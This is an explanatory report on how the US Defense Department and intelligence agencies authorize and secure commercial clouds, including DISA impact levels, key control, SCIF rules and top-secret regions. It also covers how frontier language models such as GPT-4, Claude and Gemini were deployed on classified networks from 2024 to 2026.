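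DISA's rules allow the department to control its own encryption keys in three ways. The mission owner can keep the keys in equipment on the department's network. It can rent a dedicated hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing and using keys, that only the mission owner manages. Or it can use the cloud provider's key management service, if the NSA has evaluated and approved that service.

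An NSA evaluation takes at least three months. The evaluators examine how the service is built and whether an attacker could reach the keys or the data through its web interface or underlying architecture. They prefer to test the platform directly, but accept the vendor's word where that isn't feasible. The evidence for a claim that the customer controls the keys can therefore differ considerably between services.

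A mission owner can dispose of data by deleting the encryption key and leaving the encrypted files in place. DISA calls this cryptographic erasure. It is often the only practical method in a cloud, because the provider's systems copy and move data between disks, which makes it hard to tell which disks to wipe.

If a planner uploads a Top Secret annex to an IL6 document store by mistake, the mission owner can delete the file's encryption key without telling the provider that the annex was there. The mission owner must do the same for any backups. This works well only if the file has its own key, because deleting a key that covers the whole archive would destroy every other plan too. DISA therefore forbids using a single key for all or large parts of a mission owner's data.

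When a provider supplies finished software, the mission owner often has no direct control over storage, so the provider has to build in encryption and deletion for individual files or records and let the mission owner operate them. Some applications cannot support customer-held keys. The mission owner then has to assess the risk before moving data in, and its authorizing official has to accept that there may be no reliable way to destroy the data later.

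### What remains readable while a model runs

DISA requires encryption at rest for data in persistent storage. The requirement explicitly excludes customer data that a service processes in real time and does not keep, and nearly all of a language model's work is this kind of processing.

Encryption at rest protects the copy of the weights on the disk, but not the decrypted copy that a running model needs in memory. Memory also holds, in readable form, the user's question, any attached documents, the answer as the model produces it, and the intermediate results the server keeps so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word.

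Cryptographic erasure does not remove unencrypted copies, such as a model already loaded in memory. If the mission owner deletes the key to the weights, nobody can load the model from that stored file again, but the loaded model can still be used until someone shuts it down. DISA recognizes the general problem in its instructions for data spills, which tell mission owners to remove unencrypted copies separately, for instance from the memory of a running virtual machine.

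An administrator who controls the hypervisor might be able to read the memory that holds a running model's weights. So might malicious software with the same privileges, or a technician with access to the hardware. Confidential computing can block some of this access. Without it, the security of the weights depends on the enclave's boundary, the physical security of the room and the honesty of the people who work inside.

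Readable weights can also end up back on a disk. When a program crashes, engineers sometimes save its memory to a file to diagnose the problem, and that file may include part or all of the model. DISA counts any data that a service retains as persistent storage, so the encryption rule should apply to customer data in the crash file. It is less clear whether the rule also covers the developer's weights, because DISA wrote it for customer data.

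## Who authorizes a cloud and who is responsible for what

A Defense Department office, or mission owner, needs two approvals before it can put sensitive information in a commercial cloud. DISA's authorizing official, who can accept risk on the agency's behalf, grants the cloud service a provisional authorization. The mission owner's authorizing official then grants an authority to operate for the system the office wants to run there.

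The department's general rules require officials to assess an IT service but do not require them to authorize it. According to DISA, the chief information officer required both steps for cloud services because of their risks.

DISA's reviewers can check whether a service isolates its customers from one another, but they can't know which documents a command will upload or who will get an account, so the command's official has to judge those risks. DISA describes a provisional authorization as a "provisional or partial" acceptance of risk and also requires an authority to operate at every impact level.

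Rice stresses that a provisional authorization belongs to a specific service, not to the company that sells it. A company could therefore have IL6 approval for its storage service but not for a new AI service in the same building. At IL2, a FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization automatically counts as a provisional authorization, which DISA can withdraw with a written memo.

Who signs the authorization also determines who can use the service. If an Army official authorizes a cloud service without DISA, only the Army can use it. If the chief information officer and DISA designate it as an enterprise service, it can receive an enterprise authority to operate that any part of the department can reuse. Reusing that authority could save many offices from repeating the review of a chat assistant meant for the whole department.

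### From sponsor to authorization at IL6

Suppose a company sells a commercial cloud and wants to host Secret work in its own data center. DISA does not set out the process as a single sequence, and some steps can overlap, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A Defense Department component sponsors the service and applies through DISA's cloud authorization website.
2. The department or another federal agency awards the company a contract that requires access to classified information. The contract comes with a form DD-254, which tells the contractor what classified information the work involves and how to protect it.
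3. DCSA clears the facility. The people who will manage the service need clearances too, including the company's top management.
4. The company hires an accredited independent assessor, which tests the service against the IL6 requirements and writes a security assessment report.
5. DISA and DCSA jointly validate the report, and DISA's cloud assessment team prepares an overall determination of risk.
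6. DISA's authorizing official decides whether to grant the provisional authorization, and DISA lists an approved service in the department's catalog.
7. Each mission owner obtains its own authority to operate before putting Secret information in the service.

The company under assessment pays the assessor, which creates a possible conflict of interest. To guard against this, an outside body accredits the assessors, FedRAMP gives final approval, and DISA and DCSA review the results. The department may also run its own penetration tests, or simulated attacks, on an IL6 cloud at any time in coordination with the provider.

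The mission owner starts with a business case, which must consider DISA's own cloud services as an alternative. DISA also expects the mission owner to register the system's network ports and protocols, apply for permission to connect, and name an organization to defend the system. DISA's *Best Practices Guide for Department of Defense Cloud Mission Owners* (2015), a collection of lessons from pilot projects that does not have the force of policy, lists the typical evidence for an authority to operate, including a network diagram, a list of software, a security plan and a vulnerability report.

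The authorizing official must also read the evidence behind the provisional authorization, because a weakness that DISA could accept for the service in general may be too risky for this mission. In that case, the mission owner has to add a safeguard or get the provider to add one, and the contract has to reflect any change the provider makes.

### Why the contract normally comes first

A new provider needs a classified contract before DCSA will clear its building for IL6. But for a commercial cloud outside government premises, the department's acquisition rules normally require the provider to have a provisional authorization at the right level before the department awards the contract.

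Taken together, these rules would shut out any newcomer that did not already have its cloud in a cleared building. DISA acknowledges the problem, and its guide contains two other ways around it:

- The chief information officer can waive the requirement for prior authorization.
- The department can award a contract for a private cloud in US government facilities, in which case the provider needs its authorization only before the cloud goes into operation.

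A software company can also avoid building a classified data center by running its product on another company's authorized IL6 cloud. The product still needs its own provisional authorization, but the building and much of the infrastructure have already passed review. This is the obvious route for an AI developer without a cleared facility.

### Changes to the process since 2024

Parts of the process in the January 2025 guide were out of date when it was issued or have changed since. For IL4 and IL5, DISA preferred applicants with an authorization from FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board, on which the Defense Department had a seat, but the government had replaced that board with a new FedRAMP Board in 2024.

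In September 2025 the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the Risk Management Framework, the general process behind authorities to operate. The construct has five phases, from design to operations, and relies more on automation and continuous monitoring than on periodic paperwork. It could change how a mission owner gets and keeps an authority to operate. Replacing the framework would not automatically remove the separate approval for cloud services, because that approval comes from the chief information officer's decision about clouds.

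### Where each party's duties end

An authorization boundary marks which parts of a system an approval covers. DISA draws one boundary around the cloud service, which the provisional authorization covers, and another around the mission owner's system, which the authority to operate covers. Where the line between them falls depends on the kind of service.

| Kind of service | Inside the cloud provider's boundary | Inside the mission owner's boundary |
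|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Physical network, storage, servers and hypervisors | Virtual machines and networks, operating systems, applications and their stored data |
| Platform | The infrastructure, plus any operating systems and platform applications the provider manages | Any operating systems and platform applications the mission owner manages, plus the applications it adds |
| Software | The finished application and everything that supports it | User accounts, other settings the mission owner controls, and its rules for using the service |

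With all three kinds of service, the mission owner is responsible for any encryption it manages and any extra access controls it adds.

Who patches a serious flaw in an operating system depends on what a command rents. If it rents infrastructure, its own staff must patch every virtual machine that uses that system. If it rents finished software, the provider does the patching. If it rents a platform, responsibility depends on who manages the operating system, which the two sides need to settle in writing before a flaw appears. DISA requires a service-level agreement, which sets out what each side must deliver, to record how security duties are divided.

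Commands that rent infrastructure sometimes expect too much of the provider. DISA warned in 2015 that the provider supplies security tools, but the mission owner has to activate and manage them. The mission owner is also responsible for backups. The 2015 guide lists a weekly image of every virtual machine as one method, though a possibly excessive one. If one of those machines stored a model's weights, every image of it would contain another copy to protect.

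After DISA authorizes a service, it must still maintain a cloud access point, keep the catalog of approved services, and pass providers' monitoring reports to the people who need them.

The department also has cybersecurity service providers, organizations that US Cyber Command authorizes to monitor the department's systems and respond to attacks. Rice counted 23 in 2018. Some defend the connection between the department's networks and the cloud, and some defend a particular mission owner's systems and data. The mission owner must make sure that this second job is being done and is funded. It can use a commercial company, including the cloud provider, but it remains responsible for the work.

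### Inherited controls and liability

A mission owner can inherit the provider's physical security controls, meaning it can count them as part of its own system's protection without inspecting the data center itself, because DISA has already reviewed them. Rice notes that some controls remain shared. For example, the provider controls which of its administrators can reach the infrastructure, while the mission owner controls access to whatever it builds there.

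A mission owner also inherits the provider's weaknesses. In a layered service, these can come from a company the mission owner has no contract with. In DISA's example, company A sells the software, company B runs the infrastructure and company C owns the data center.

An infrastructure provider's authorization does not automatically cover another company's software running on that infrastructure. The software provider needs its own authorization, because an application has to meet many of the same requirements as the infrastructure under it. If the infrastructure provider has no authorization, DISA assesses the infrastructure as part of the software provider's service, but the infrastructure provider cannot then sell it separately as an authorized service. A data center owner never receives a provisional authorization for its building. The independent assessor checks an unclassified building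 as part of the cloud service, and a classified building needs a clearance from DCSA.

If A holds the contract with the department, it is responsible for the whole chain's compliance. It must disclose the other cloud services it uses and include the department's security requirements in its subcontracts. If B loses its authorization, A may lose its own. If nobody fixes the cause, A may also be in breach of contract, even if the fault was in a hypervisor that A could not inspect or repair. A's main protection is its subcontract with B, which can require B to keep its authorization and to pay for the consequences if it doesn't.

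The same liability applies to an integrator that only combines other companies' services. DISA requires every cloud service in the package to have a provisional authorization at the appropriate level. This rule is harder to apply to model files, because a developer that supplies the files but operates nothing does not clearly provide a cloud service.

### A developer's model on another company's cloud

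Suppose an AI developer licenses its model to an integrator. The integrator builds a chat assistant for Secret documents, runs it on a large cloud company's IL6 infrastructure, and sells the assistant to a military command. The developer delivers the weights but has no access to the classified system.

Under DISA's definitions, the integrator is a cloud provider selling software, the cloud company is its subcontractor, and the command is the mission owner. The table applies DISA's general rules to this arrangement, but a real contract could divide some of the work differently.

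| Task | Cloud company | Integrator | Command | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Hypervisors, servers and physical network | Operating systems, the assistant and the software that runs the model | Its own settings only | New model versions, if the license requires them |
| Access | Its own administrators and the building | Administrators of the assistant | User accounts | None |
| Logging | Infrastructure logs | Application logs | States in the contract which logs it needs | Whatever the contract allows |
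| Incident reporting | Incidents in the infrastructure | Incidents in the assistant, and compliance of the whole chain | Arranges for a cybersecurity service provider | No assigned role |
| Encryption keys | Offers a key service or hardware for storing keys | Builds encryption into the assistant | Controls the keys to its own data | No assigned role |

Providers must fix high and critical vulnerabilities within 30 days and moderate ones within 90. These deadlines work well for outdated server software, which a scanner can find, but less well for flaws in the model's behavior, such as ignoring its instructions when given certain prompts. The integrator might be able to filter those prompts, but normally only the developer can retrain the model, and DISA's rules apply to the developer only through its contract with the integrator.

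Under DISA's rules, the cloud provider owns the logs its service creates unless the contract specifies otherwise, and the command owns the logs it creates itself. The integrator's logs might show a user copying unusual amounts of text or trying to reach the model files. The cybersecurity service provider can look for such signs only if it receives the logs, so DISA tells mission owners to involve that provider before they buy the cloud service. A developer that normally watches for misuse of its model would see none of this evidence unless the government agreed to share it.

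**Incident reports.** A provider must send its first report within one hour of its security team deciding that an incident is reportable. The report can be incomplete. At IL6, the provider must send it by SIPRNet email or by secure phone or fax. The January 2025 guide is inconsistent about who receives it. Under one passage, providers send all IL6 reports to the organization defending the mission owner's system. Under another, Cyber Command coordinates reports about infrastructure dedicated to the department, and providers do not send them directly to that organization. The integrator's incident response plan should therefore name the recipient.

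Stealing the model's weights would probably count as a reportable incident even if the thief took no Secret documents. DISA defines a breach to include unauthorized access to systems that store or process government data, and the model runs on such a system. The definition fits less clearly if the thief is an administrator with authorized access. In either case, the provider has to notify the government. The provider's plan must also cover how other affected "individuals or entities" will find out. That phrase could include the model's developer, though DISA does not name developers.

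Responding to the incident could create another copy of the weights. DISA requires providers to preserve affected systems as evidence, which may involve saving the contents of their memory and drives. The evidence file from the assistant could contain some or all of the model. Only the government may hold the encryption keys for evidence from its environment, and the developer could be unable to open or delete the file containing its model.

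The command controls the encryption keys to its own data, but DISA does not say who should control the key to a developer's weights when they are part of a finished product. The integrator could hold that key, or the developer's license could require a different arrangement.

DISA's appendix summarizing everyone's responsibilities does not assign the confidentiality of the model weights to any role, and it does not mention model developers. The closest entry makes cloud providers responsible for cybersecurity in "their infrastructure and service offerings". Since the boundary for finished software includes everything that supports the application, the integrator would have to protect the weights as one component of the assistant.

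The integrator owes that duty to the department, while the developer's right to protection comes from its license. Under DISA's supply-chain rules, the developer is itself a possible source of danger, because the integrator must plan how to avoid counterfeit, unreliable or malicious components. That concern is reasonable for the command, but planning for it does not stop someone from stealing a genuine model.

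The responsibilities change if the command rents the IL6 infrastructure itself and hires the integrator to install the model there. DISA then treats the integrator as acting for the mission owner. The operating system, the assistant and the stored weights now fall inside the command's boundary, so the command becomes responsible for patching the software and encrypting the files. Responsibility could shift this way even if the weights stayed on the same servers.

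### Monitoring and revocation

After DISA authorizes a service, the provider has to scan it for vulnerabilities every month and pay for an independent assessment every year. FedRAMP's process covers monitoring of the FedRAMP controls, DISA's process covers monitoring of the controls DISA adds, and the mission owner monitors anything it has added in its contract. For example, if a command's contract limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the model weights, the command has to check that the limit is working.

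DISA lists thirteen controls that mission owners can put in their IL5 and IL6 contracts. One protects against unauthorized physical connections to the network. The assessment for a provisional authorization doesn't cover all thirteen, so a mission owner that assumes DISA has checked a particular control may be wrong.

A provider that can't fix a vulnerability on time can ask the department's cloud authorizing official to accept the risk or lower its severity rating. The provider must keep a record of these exceptions. If it misses the deadline without one, FedRAMP or DISA can demand a corrective action plan.

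Providers must give the department 30 days' notice of a significant change and have an independent assessor examine the service afterwards. FedRAMP defines a significant change as one that alters the scope of the authorization or affects the service's boundary. Moving the assistant to a new data center would almost certainly qualify. Replacing its model with a more capable one might not, because the servers and software could stay the same. The new weights could still be much more attractive to a thief, and the command might have no formal occasion to reconsider how they are protected.

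A change of ownership gets a separate review. The provider must notify DISA, the chief information officer and the mission owners six months before the transition, which gives mission owners time to remove their data. The same rule applies to the sale of an underlying cloud provider. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to the sale of an AI developer that had only supplied the model.

New security requirements take effect when DISA publishes them, but services already under monitoring have 30 days to submit a plan and until their next annual assessment to comply. Two IL6 services can therefore follow different versions of the rules for up to a year.

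DISA can revoke a provisional authorization if the service loses its FedRAMP authorization, or if the provider fails to meet its security duties or makes an unapproved change that affects risk. DISA calls revocation an "extreme measure" and says the department will first work with the provider to fix the problem. If DISA revokes the authorization, the mission owners' officials have to reconsider the systems they approved based on it. In the example of the chat assistant, the integrator could lose its authorization and the command could lose its assistant because of a failure by the cloud company, even though the developer's model had not changed.

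## Top-secret cloud regions

DISA's guide covers clouds only up to the Secret level, so top-secret clouds, which journalists call "IL7", follow rules from other authorities, mainly the intelligence agencies. These clouds began with a 2013 contract between the CIA and Amazon. Like IL6 clouds, they use much the same technology as the providers' commercial services. They have different accreditors and stricter security requirements for their buildings, and much less public information is available about them.

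### From one CIA contract to four providers

In June 2012 the CIA invited bids for Commercial Cloud Services (C2S), a contract for a cloud that all the intelligence agencies could use. The agency wanted a copy of the winner's public cloud on government premises, run by the winner's staff, according to *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a Government Accountability Office ruling. The contract was worth up to $600 million over its base period.

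The CIA chose Amazon over IBM in February 2013, although it estimated that Amazon's bid would cost about $148 million and IBM's about $94 million. Its evaluators preferred Amazon's technical proposal and considered it less risky. IBM protested, and GAO recommended reopening the negotiations. Amazon then sued. In *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, Judge Wheeler (2013) let the original award stand because IBM had never had a real chance of winning.

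The dispute was partly about other companies' software. The CIA had asked bidders to promise that any software they provided would be free of viruses. After selecting Amazon, it agreed to limit the promise to software Amazon had developed itself. GAO objected that only Amazon got the easier terms, but Wheeler accepted the CIA's view that the clause was redundant. The narrower promise would not have covered model files from an outside AI developer, though later contracts may have different terms.

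Amazon opened its first top-secret region, Top Secret-East, in 2014. FedScoop places it in Northern Virginia. Tech Newsday's *AWS Launches Its Second Top Secret Region* (2021) dates the opening of Top Secret-West to December 2021. AWS says the two regions are more than 1,000 miles apart and that each has several groups of data centers with backup power and networking. Customers can copy data between the regions to keep working if one fails. Keeping a model available after the loss of a region would require storing its weights in both, leaving at least two copies to guard.

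In November 2020, the CIA followed its single-supplier cloud contract with Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E). Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle can compete for C2E orders for up to 15 years, according to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020). Procurement documents put the contract's value at "tens of billions" of dollars, but the CIA never disclosed an exact ceiling. It also declined to name the winners to C4ISRNET (2020). Bloomberg Government's *CIA Competing Single-Award Cloud Integration Contract* reports that the five companies confirmed their participation. The CIA planned a separate contract for an integrator to help agencies buy from the five clouds and manage work across them.

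Four of the five companies have announced top-secret clouds:

| Provider | Cloud | Dates | Published accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Top Secret-East and Top Secret-West | Opened in 2014 and 2021 | Directive 503 |
| Microsoft | Azure Government Top Secret | Authorized by August 2021 | Directive 503, in buildings that meet Directive 705 |
| Oracle | National Security Regions | Announced in September 2020; authorized for Top Secret and compartmented work in August 2023 | Designed for Directive 503, in buildings that meet Directive 705 |
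| Google | Google Distributed Cloud Hosted | Authorized in April 2024 | Top Secret, for both the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department |

The Microsoft date comes from Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021), the Oracle dates from Oracle press releases (2020, 2023), and the Google date from SiliconANGLE (2024).

According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, customers can host and manage Google's product on their own premises, rather than in a provider's data center, with no connection to Google's commercial cloud. The CIA's original arrangement, C2S, was similar but required the provider to operate the cloud. Top-secret services can therefore differ in whose employees have administrator access to the machines that hold a model's weights.

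### Directive 503 and the acceptance of risk

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common policy for the intelligence agencies through numbered directives. Directive 503, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, governs how an agency decides that a computer system is safe enough to use. ODNI issued the current version in October 2024 to replace one from 2015. It covers systems that handle compartmented information, as well as systems at any classification that the intelligence agencies operate and mostly fund through their own budget.

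A security assessor first examines the system and reports on its weaknesses. An authorizing official, who must be a government employee, weighs that report against the agency's need for the system. The official can authorize the system, with or without conditions, or refuse. The assessor cannot also be the authorizing official. For services that many intelligence agencies share, the authorizing official is normally the intelligence community's chief information officer.

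The official may delegate decisions about less sensitive systems, but not if a breach could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect. ODNI measures that effect in the same terms as DISA, so a developer's loss from a stolen model may again matter little. ODNI also says the main goal of risk management is to protect an agency's ability to perform its mission.

Agencies are supposed to reuse one another's security assessments. If one agency has assessed a chat assistant in a top-secret region, another agency that wants to use it should normally accept that assessment and test only the differences in its own setup. The second agency's authorizing official can still demand more testing. Because assessments are reused, a mistake in the first one can spread to other agencies. ODNI acknowledges that on connected systems, a risk one agency accepts is "effectively accepted by all".

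AWS's descriptions of its top-secret cloud cite Revision 4 of the NIST control catalog, although DISA moved to Revision 5 in 2024. The regions may still use the older controls, since older systems can keep running under their existing authorizations until an agency reassesses them. Amazon may also have updated the controls without updating its web pages.

### Directive 705 and the construction of a SCIF

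ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (Directive 705, 2010) requires intelligence agencies to process, store, use and discuss compartmented information only in an accredited SCIF. If an analyst sends a compartmented report to a language model, both the analyst's room and the server room must be SCIFs. The rule does not cover Top Secret information outside any compartment.

The construction details are in separate standards and technical specifications, not in the directive. The standards cover three kinds of protection that matter for a data center.

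The walls, floor and ceiling of the perimeter have to form a continuous barrier. Walls normally run up to the structural ceiling, because an intruder could climb over a wall that stopped at a suspended ceiling. Builders seal the gaps around pipes and cables and put bars across large ducts. They also limit how much sound escapes, so people outside can't follow a conversation.

Door contacts and motion sensors detect anyone who enters an unoccupied SCIF and alert a monitoring station, which sends guards. The walls have to delay an intruder long enough for the guards to arrive. ODNI's *ICS 705-1*, the physical security standard, requires the accrediting official to weigh threats against vulnerabilities and add protection at an acceptable cost. The official can also consider "security in depth", outer layers such as fences and patrols that may stop an intruder before they reach the SCIF. Motion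 sensors are less useful in a server room where technicians work all night, so the agency has to rely more on entry records and supervision there.

Computers give off faint radio waves and can leak electrical traces of their activity through power lines. A spy with sensitive equipment nearby may be able to reconstruct some of the data from these signals. The government calls both this problem and the defenses against it TEMPEST. The defenses include metal shielding in walls or cabinets, filters on power lines, and distance from places where outsiders could listen.

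Shielding requirements vary between SCIFs. A certified TEMPEST authority, who is a government employee, reviews the design and makes the final decision on any countermeasures, according to a presentation by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024). In a cloud that hosts a frontier model, shielding probably does more to protect passwords and encryption keys than to protect the full set of weights. Keys are short, but a spy would have to capture terabytes of data from a weak signal to copy the model.

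An agency head can waive the construction rules for a documented mission need, either to allow weaker protection than the rules set or to require stronger protection. The head may delegate this power, but not to the official who accredits the SCIF. Other agencies have to accept a SCIF that needed no waiver, under the terms in ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016). A SCIF accredited under older construction rules can keep its accreditation until its next re-accreditation.

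### How defense users buy these services

C2E serves the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department has its own contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which it awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022 with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The contract covers unclassified, Secret and Top Secret services, so a command does not need a separate contract for each classification.

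A command that wants a cloud service describes what it needs, including the classification level. The companies can then compete for a task order, which is an order for specific services under the main contract. DISA manages the ordering process. A command could buy storage for public documents and a Top Secret analysis service through the same contract, even from different companies. ExecutiveBiz's *Google Distributed Cloud Achieves DOD Impact Level 6 Authorization* mentions Google's work for the Navy under the contract.

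A place on the contract does not replace security approval. Google won its place in 2022, but Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced the IL6 authorization for Google Distributed Cloud only in May 2025, more than a year after the product's Top Secret authorization. A provider can get Top Secret approval before Secret approval because different authorities grant them.

### Planned and existing capacity

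Amazon plans the largest announced expansion of government AI computing. On November 24, 2025, it said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across Amazon's Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

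Top-secret capacity is hard to estimate from these figures. Amazon did not divide the total among the three kinds of region, and GovCloud handles unclassified information, so the top-secret share could be most of the 1.3 gigawatts or a small fraction of it. The $50 billion is a maximum, and the announcement gave no completion date. Amazon expected to break ground in 2026, and classified data centers must be accredited after they are built, so little of this capacity is likely to be running Top Secret work in 2026.

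Announcements can also make it unclear whether a region is planned or already running. In June 2025, Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* reported that Amazon intended to have its Secret-West region running by the end of the year. In November, Amazon listed Secret-West among the expansions it had made between 2018 and 2025, which suggests that the region had opened. Like the two top-secret regions, it counts as existing infrastructure, but Amazon has not published the computing capacity of any of the three.

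### Comparison with an IL6 cloud

| | IL6 cloud | Top-secret region |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditor | DISA authorizes the service, then each mission owner's official authorizes its own system | For intelligence work, an agency's authorizing official or the intelligence community's chief information officer; the Defense Department can grant its own approval |
| Building | A facility approved for Secret processing; DISA does not require a SCIF | A SCIF if the region holds compartmented information |
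| Staff | US citizens with at least a Tier 3 investigation and a Secret clearance for administrators with access to customer data | Cleared US citizens, according to Amazon and Oracle; neither directive sets an investigation tier |
| Network | SIPRNet or another approved circuit | Classified government networks, including JWICS |
| Public documentation | Detailed requirements and a catalog of authorized services | General directives and short descriptions from providers |

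In practice, Secret and top-secret clouds can be more alike than the table suggests. Microsoft's Secret cloud has both IL6 and Directive 503 authorizations and runs in buildings that meet Directive 705. Oracle's National Security Regions handle both Secret and top-secret work in SCIF-standard buildings, according to an Oracle data sheet (2024). Moving a model from such a Secret cloud to a top-secret one might therefore add little physical protection.

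Like IL6 clouds, these regions have network connections, although providers call the regions air-gapped. Oracle connects its regions only to classified government networks, and AWS offers dedicated lines from customers' own sites.

### What is not public

The exact locations and sizes of the top-secret regions, the number of AI chips in them, and the full list of agencies that use them are not public. The providers have not published their security assessments or the conditions that officials attached to their authorizations. Microsoft tells customers to ask their account representative for details of its top-secret authorizations.

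It is also unclear whether any of the buildings have waivers. Agencies must report waivers to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which keeps an inventory of SCIFs, but Directive 705 does not require anyone to publish the waivers. The published rules may also change, since ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* carries a notice that the community's policies are under review.

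Public documents do not contain enough information for an AI developer to judge how well one of these regions would protect its weights. The developer would need cleared staff to read the security assessment, and the government or cloud provider would have to agree to show it to them. Otherwise, the developer would have to rely on the accreditation.

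## Frontier models on classified networks since 2024

A company can announce a model for a government cloud long before officials authorize the service, and users may wait even longer for access. In December 2025, for example, Defense Department officials said ChatGPT and Grok would soon be available on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform. Staff got access at the end of August 2026.

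The table separates these stages for the main deployments since 2024. It includes GenAI.mil, which runs at IL5, because press reports often mention it alongside the classified systems.

| Model and host | Level | Announced | Authorized | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure Government Top Secret | Top Secret | May 2024 | Still pending when the system went live in May 2024; Microsoft announced approval in 2025 | Extent not public |
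| Claude 3 and 3.5 on Palantir's platform, hosted by AWS | IL6 | November 2024 | Palantir's environment already had IL6 authorization | From November 2024 until about October 2026, including later Claude models |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | IL6 and Top Secret | 2025 | The cloud itself: Top Secret in April 2024, IL6 in May 2025 | Extent not public |
| Claude Gov | Classified | 2025 | Not public | Yes, but dates and sites are not public |
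| Gemini on GenAI.mil | IL5 | December 2025 | IL5 | From December 2025 |
| Grok and OpenAI models on the department's classified networks | Classified | February 2026 | Not public | On Palantir's Maven system by September 2026 |
| Products of eight companies | IL6 and "IL7" | May 2026 | Unclear for some of the companies | Varies by company |
| ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | IL5 | December 2025 | IL5, by August 2026 | From August 31, 2026 |

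### The first models, 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 into a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies, Fortune (2024) reported. CDO Magazine's *Microsoft Helps Pentagon Leverage GPT-4 in Secret Cloud, Without Internet* (2024) says the model was hosted on Azure Government Top Secret and that Microsoft spent 18 months on the project. The model did not learn from what users typed into it. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, explained that if it did, it might later reveal one user's questions to another.

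GZERO Media reported that the system went live on May 9 but still needed testing and accreditation before agencies could use it. Six days later, CDO Magazine described the Defense Department as already using it. That description was probably premature, since officials would have had to finish testing and accreditation within a week.

Anthropic's Claude became available on a Secret-level cloud six months later. On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 through Palantir's AI Platform, which runs on AWS. According to the full release, reprinted as TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), Claude had become accessible on the platform earlier that month.

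The release attributes the IL6 accreditation to Palantir's environment, not to Claude. Palantir ran the model with SageMaker, a separately accredited Amazon service for building and running AI models. By April 2025, Palantir also listed Bedrock, Amazon's service for using ready-made models from several developers. Anthropic therefore did not need its own classified data center.

Several sources describe Anthropic as the first or only AI developer on classified networks, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier system. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* said Claude was the only chatbot from an AI developer available on those networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* makes the narrower claim that Anthropic was the only original GenAI.mil partner whose models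 were also part of the department's classified work. This claim is safer because Microsoft built its GPT-4 system for the intelligence agencies and sold it under its own name.

More options followed in 2025. Microsoft announced that its Azure OpenAI service had been approved at Secret and Top Secret. Google offered Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, its product for disconnected networks, though the authorization for Google's cloud would not automatically cover Gemini. Anthropic released Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

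In the summer of 2025 the department also gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for "frontier AI projects", according to DefenseScoop. The contracts did not by themselves put any model on a classified network. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply GenAI.mil, it said that classified networks would need a separate agreement, The Decoder reported.

### Three routes into a classified cloud

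Developers have put their models on classified networks in three main ways: through a cloud provider's own model service, through an integrator's platform, and on dedicated hardware that stays disconnected from the provider.

With a model service, the cloud provider installs a copy of the model in its classified region and offers it alongside storage and databases. A customer's program sends text to an address inside the region and receives the model's answer. Microsoft's GPT-4 system worked roughly this way. Customers do not have to manage the model's servers, and many can share one installation. Each customer still needs an application that sends the right documents to the model and shows the answer to the right people.

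Palantir, an integrator, supplies that application through the Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organizing intelligence and other data. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report from October 2026, describes Claude's use in Maven. Analysts organized satellite images and drone footage on the platform, and the data then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible military targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

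Suppose an analyst wants to know what changed at an airfield over the past week. The platform would check which records the analyst may see, send the relevant ones to the model with the question, and show the answer beside the original images so the analyst can check it. The analyst would not need to use the model directly and might not notice if the integrator replaced it, though engineers would, because the instructions they wrote for one model may not work as well with another.

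The integrator's platform can also depend on a cloud provider's model service, as Palantir's does when it uses Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic then supplies the model, Amazon runs Bedrock, and Palantir sells the product that the analyst sees.

The third route puts the cloud in the customer's own building, as Google Distributed Cloud allows. Someone has to bring in the model and every later version through an approved transfer process. This suits an office that must keep working when its outside connections fail, or that does not want its data in a provider's data center.

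With dedicated hardware, each site needs its own AI chips, which may sit idle at night, and its own copy of the model weights. Ten disconnected sites would have at least ten copies to guard, in buildings of varying quality. A shared model service could serve the same ten offices from one or two regions.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil gives Defense Department staff access to commercial AI models in one place. The department launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini for Government (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Because it runs at IL5, users may enter CUI but not classified information. A logistics officer could use it to draft a plan for moving fuel, but would have to switch to a Secret system to add a classified date for the operation.

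The department said that more than 1.3 million people had used the platform by May 1, 2026. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at almost 1.7 million by early July, a little over half of those eligible. These totals do not measure regular use, because someone who tried the platform once in January may count the same as a daily user.

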